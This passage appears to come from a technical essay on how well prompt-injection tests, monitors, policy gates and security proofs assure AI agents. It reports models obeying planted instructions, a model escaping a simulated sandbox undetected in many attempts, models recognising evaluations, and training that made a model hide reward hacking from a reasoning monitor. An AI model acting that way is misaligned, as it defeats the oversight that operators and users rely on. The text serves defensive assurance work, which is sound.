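Repeated runs matter more in another of Anthropic's results. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on.

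Zero successes don't imply a rate of zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

For 720 independent attempts, the bound is 3/720, or about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario use the same task and planted text, so a model that resists once will probably resist again. If all ten runs of each scenario always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the bound would be 3/72, or about 4%. The 4% bound is the appropriate one for new scenarios.

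Running each scenario ten times still helps catch attacks that work only some of the time. An attack that works 30% of the time would succeed at least once in ten runs with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, so the test probably missed few such attacks among its 72 scenarios. Testing three models didn't add scenarios, because all three faced the same 72.

The result also provides almost no evidence about auto mode itself. Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so auto mode had only about two attacks to stop and the models resisted the rest without it. Anthropic presents the result as evidence that auto mode reduces the risk of prompt injection, but it also describes the figures as a "measurement of the underlying model",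 because the test left out the safeguards in its browser extension.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did worse, but its results reveal more about a monitor's effect. Attacks succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access and 42 of 720 (5.83%) with Auto-review. Auto-review mode cut successful attacks by about 70%, though Codex's sandbox may account for some of the reduction. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so they may be out of date.

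Even the 42 successes are hard to interpret without a breakdown by scenario. They could come from five scenarios that fail almost every time, which OpenAI could study and fix, or from 42 scenarios that each fail once.

### How many tests a low rate needs

The same formula gives the number of tests needed to show that a miss rate is below p. With no misses at all, it takes about 3/p independent unsafe actions:

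| Miss rate to rule out | Unsafe actions needed, with no misses | Time to collect them at 20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 3 months |
| 1% | 299 | 15 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 12 years |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 12,500 years |

A single miss raises the requirement to about 4.7/p. Safe actions don't count towards it because they can't reveal a miss.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, made this argument about aircraft in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

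They also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. A program that handles one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input could reach the one-in-a-billion target in 16 days. The invoice assistant is closer to this case than to an aircraft. At three seconds per verdict, a monitor could judge 3,000 recorded actions in two and a half hours.

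The company would have difficulty finding 3,000 unsafe actions that really differ from one another. Ten rewordings of each of 300 actions would repeat the problem with the 72 scenarios. Someone also has to decide whether each action was unsafe, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking a program's answers often takes longer than running it.

Safety engineers have largely accepted these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the scientifically justifiable levels of reliability "relatively modest".

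Butler and Finelli write that software is simply correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. For a rule as short as the 1,000-dollar limit, a reviewer can find out which by reading it, so a guarantee about a gate this simple doesn't need a measured miss rate. The remaining doubt is whether the assumptions hold, such as the assumption that every payment goes through the gate. Test payments sent through the gate can't reveal a second route around it, however many are run.

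### Attackers who adapt

A miss rate is an average over a set of cases, but as Willison pointed out, attackers will search for the cases that a detector misses. An attacker who finds one phrasing that works can keep using it, so the miss rate for that attacker is close to 100%.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against prompt injection and similar manipulation. These defences had looked strong on fixed sets of attacks.

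The 720 attempts in that test were not adapted to the models being tested, because Trajectory Labs' attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The test therefore supports a bound for attackers who reuse existing attacks, but not for attackers who study auto mode and try to get past it.

Fixed rules should hold up better, because a gate that checks an account number returns the same result however persuasive the email was. But researchers have mostly tested rule-based defences, too, on attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. In a small independent rerun of Progent with a weak open model, the defence cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-written attack designed with the defence in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. Progent held up in this test, but one weak model and one attack template are too little to show that it would in general.

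Someone attacking a gate can look for gaps in the rule instead of ways to persuade a model. The four payments of 750 dollars exploit one such gap. The company has an advantage because it can look for these gaps by reading its own rules, and once it closes one, rewording an email won't reopen it.

### Agents that recognise a test

Even without an attacker, an agent may behave differently in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties monitors rely on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers expected.

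A Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation. The article also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

A clean test record is weaker evidence than it seems if the agent behaves better when it infers that it may be in a test, though that inference may not change its behavior. For example, 1,000 test runs with no unsafe action would usually support an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of unsafe runs. If the agent inferred in 960 of them that it might be in a test, and we discount those runs completely, the other 40 support a bound of only about 7%. Discounting them completely assumes the worst case, but the tester can't rule that case out by running more tests of the same kind.

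AISI also tested how well a monitor catches agents that have been told to escape a simulated sandbox. The monitor could read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unnamed newer model. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs.

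A monitor's miss rate therefore also depends on the agent. If the invoice company upgrades its assistant to a more capable model without changing the monitor, last year's miss rate may no longer apply. AISI still considers monitoring useful because the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

None of this affects the static statement, because the route search never runs the agent.

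### Training an agent against its monitor

A measured rate can also become inaccurate when developers train the agent on a monitor's verdicts. The agent may learn to stop doing what the monitor penalises, or to keep doing it in ways the monitor doesn't catch. The number of alarms falls in both cases.

Google saw the second effect when a training run accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The behaviour in question was reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google had meant to discourage the shortcuts themselves. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

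- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% *more* frequent.
- The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that reads only the reasoning and catches every hack the model mentions would have missed 11.2% of hacks at the start and 36.4% at the end, although nobody had changed the monitor. A developer who counted its alarms might have concluded that the model was improving.

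This was a small run and did not train a production model. However, Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

The invoice company could have the same problem if it regularly retrained its assistant on the actions the monitor blocked. It could keep a second, different monitor out of training and use it only for measurement. Training against a gate can also teach an agent to look for gaps in the rule, but the rule would still hold for every call.

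### What a security proof is relative to

Proofs also depend on choices, which Dongol's work on prompt injection makes unusually explicit. Noninterference, a strict definition of secrecy, requires that nothing an outsider receives depends on the user's private data. This rules out many useful agents. If Alice wants her assistant to tell anyone who requests a meeting when she is free, its replies have to depend on her calendar.

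Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan and pass their calls through the same policy gate, but the reference agent's model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. A leak is a pair of possible private values, such as "free on Monday" and "busy on Monday", that the attacker can tell apart from what the agent sends. The agent is "relatively secure" if

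leaks of the agent ⊆ leaks of the reference agent.

Suppose an attacker's email instructs the assistant to send Alice's calendar, and the assistant sends it. The assistant is still secure under the definition, because the attacker could have learned the same thing by asking for a meeting. But if the assistant also holds a password-reset code and an email gets it to send the code, that is a leak under the definition, because no email would make the reference agent reveal it.

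Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove or refute this property for 25 small agents. By the main theorem, any plan is relatively secure if a gate permanently withdraws every tool a planted instruction could use, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text. If the gate acts later, the agent could read an email and then a secret while it still has its sending tool, and an instruction planted in the email could make it send the secret.

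The theorem assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single call, that the times at which the model obeys don't depend on the secrets, and that the attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing.

In one of Dongol's examples, a design is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages but not against one who can also time them. Alice approves the exact text of a reply, and the gate allows one message with that text. A planted instruction tells the assistant to send some private data instead. The gate refuses unless the data happens to match the approved reply, in which case the message goes out one step early. An attacker who can time the messages therefore learns whether the data matched.

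The company should also limit what each approval permits. In a weaker version of this example, Alice's approval allows the next message regardless of its content, so an attacker who plants an instruction can use the approval to send out her private data. Similarly, if an employee's click lets the invoice assistant make any one large payment, an attacker's payment could use up the approval meant for Hartley. The static statement would still be true in a sense, since a person did approve a payment. The statement should require approval of the particular amount and recipient.

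Like "sound", "relatively secure" doesn't mean useful, since a gate that refuses every call passes the test. Dongol therefore says one must check separately whether the agent completes its tasks.

The definition covers only leaks, so it excludes attacks that make an agent act without revealing anything, such as a forged email that gets the invoice assistant to pay 840 dollars into the wrong account. It also excludes agents whose model chooses every call, including the ordinary invoice assistant, because they have no fixed plan to give the reference agent. A version with a fixed plan could have a machine-checked proof that it is relatively secure and still pay the forged invoice.

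A customer can't use the claim "provably secure" without knowing which property the proof covers, what the attacker can see and do, which behaviour counts as acceptable, and what the running system has to match for the proof to apply. To interpret "no attack succeeded", the customer needs to know how many separate attacks were tried, whether anyone adapted them to the defence, and how many succeed with the check switched off.

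### What an assurance document should list

The company could give its customers a short document with this evidence for each check:

| | Static analysis or policy gate | Learned monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact rule, including what counts as approval | The definition of an unsafe action, and the bound on the miss rate with its confidence level |
| Coverage | The tools, routes and features that the model leaves out | How testers found or wrote the cases, and how many are separate |
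| Result | Proved, violated or unknown, with unknowns counted as open | Misses and false positives as counts, not only percentages |
| Assumptions | Who checked each one, how and when | What the monitor can read, and whether its verdicts helped train the agent |
| Attackers | What they can see and control | Whether they knew the defence and could adapt to it |
| Contribution | Known violations that the gate refused in a test | Results with the monitor switched off |
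| Cost | Legitimate tasks that the agent no longer completes | The same, plus the share of blocks that were mistakes |
| Expiry | Any change to the tools, graph, permissions or gate | Any change to the agent, the monitor or the kind of work |

A customer should read the gate's assumptions as carefully as the monitor's interval, even though the gate's entries may look stronger because they contain fewer percentages. For example, a customer can't rely on the assumption that the payment tool is the only way to pay if nobody has checked which passwords are on the machine.

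The document should also list harms by name, including those that no check covers. The company can cite the graph search and the gate for unapproved payments above 1,000 dollars, but only the monitor and its bound of 30% for a bill that an employee disputes by email. The entry for a bill disputed by telephone should be "none".
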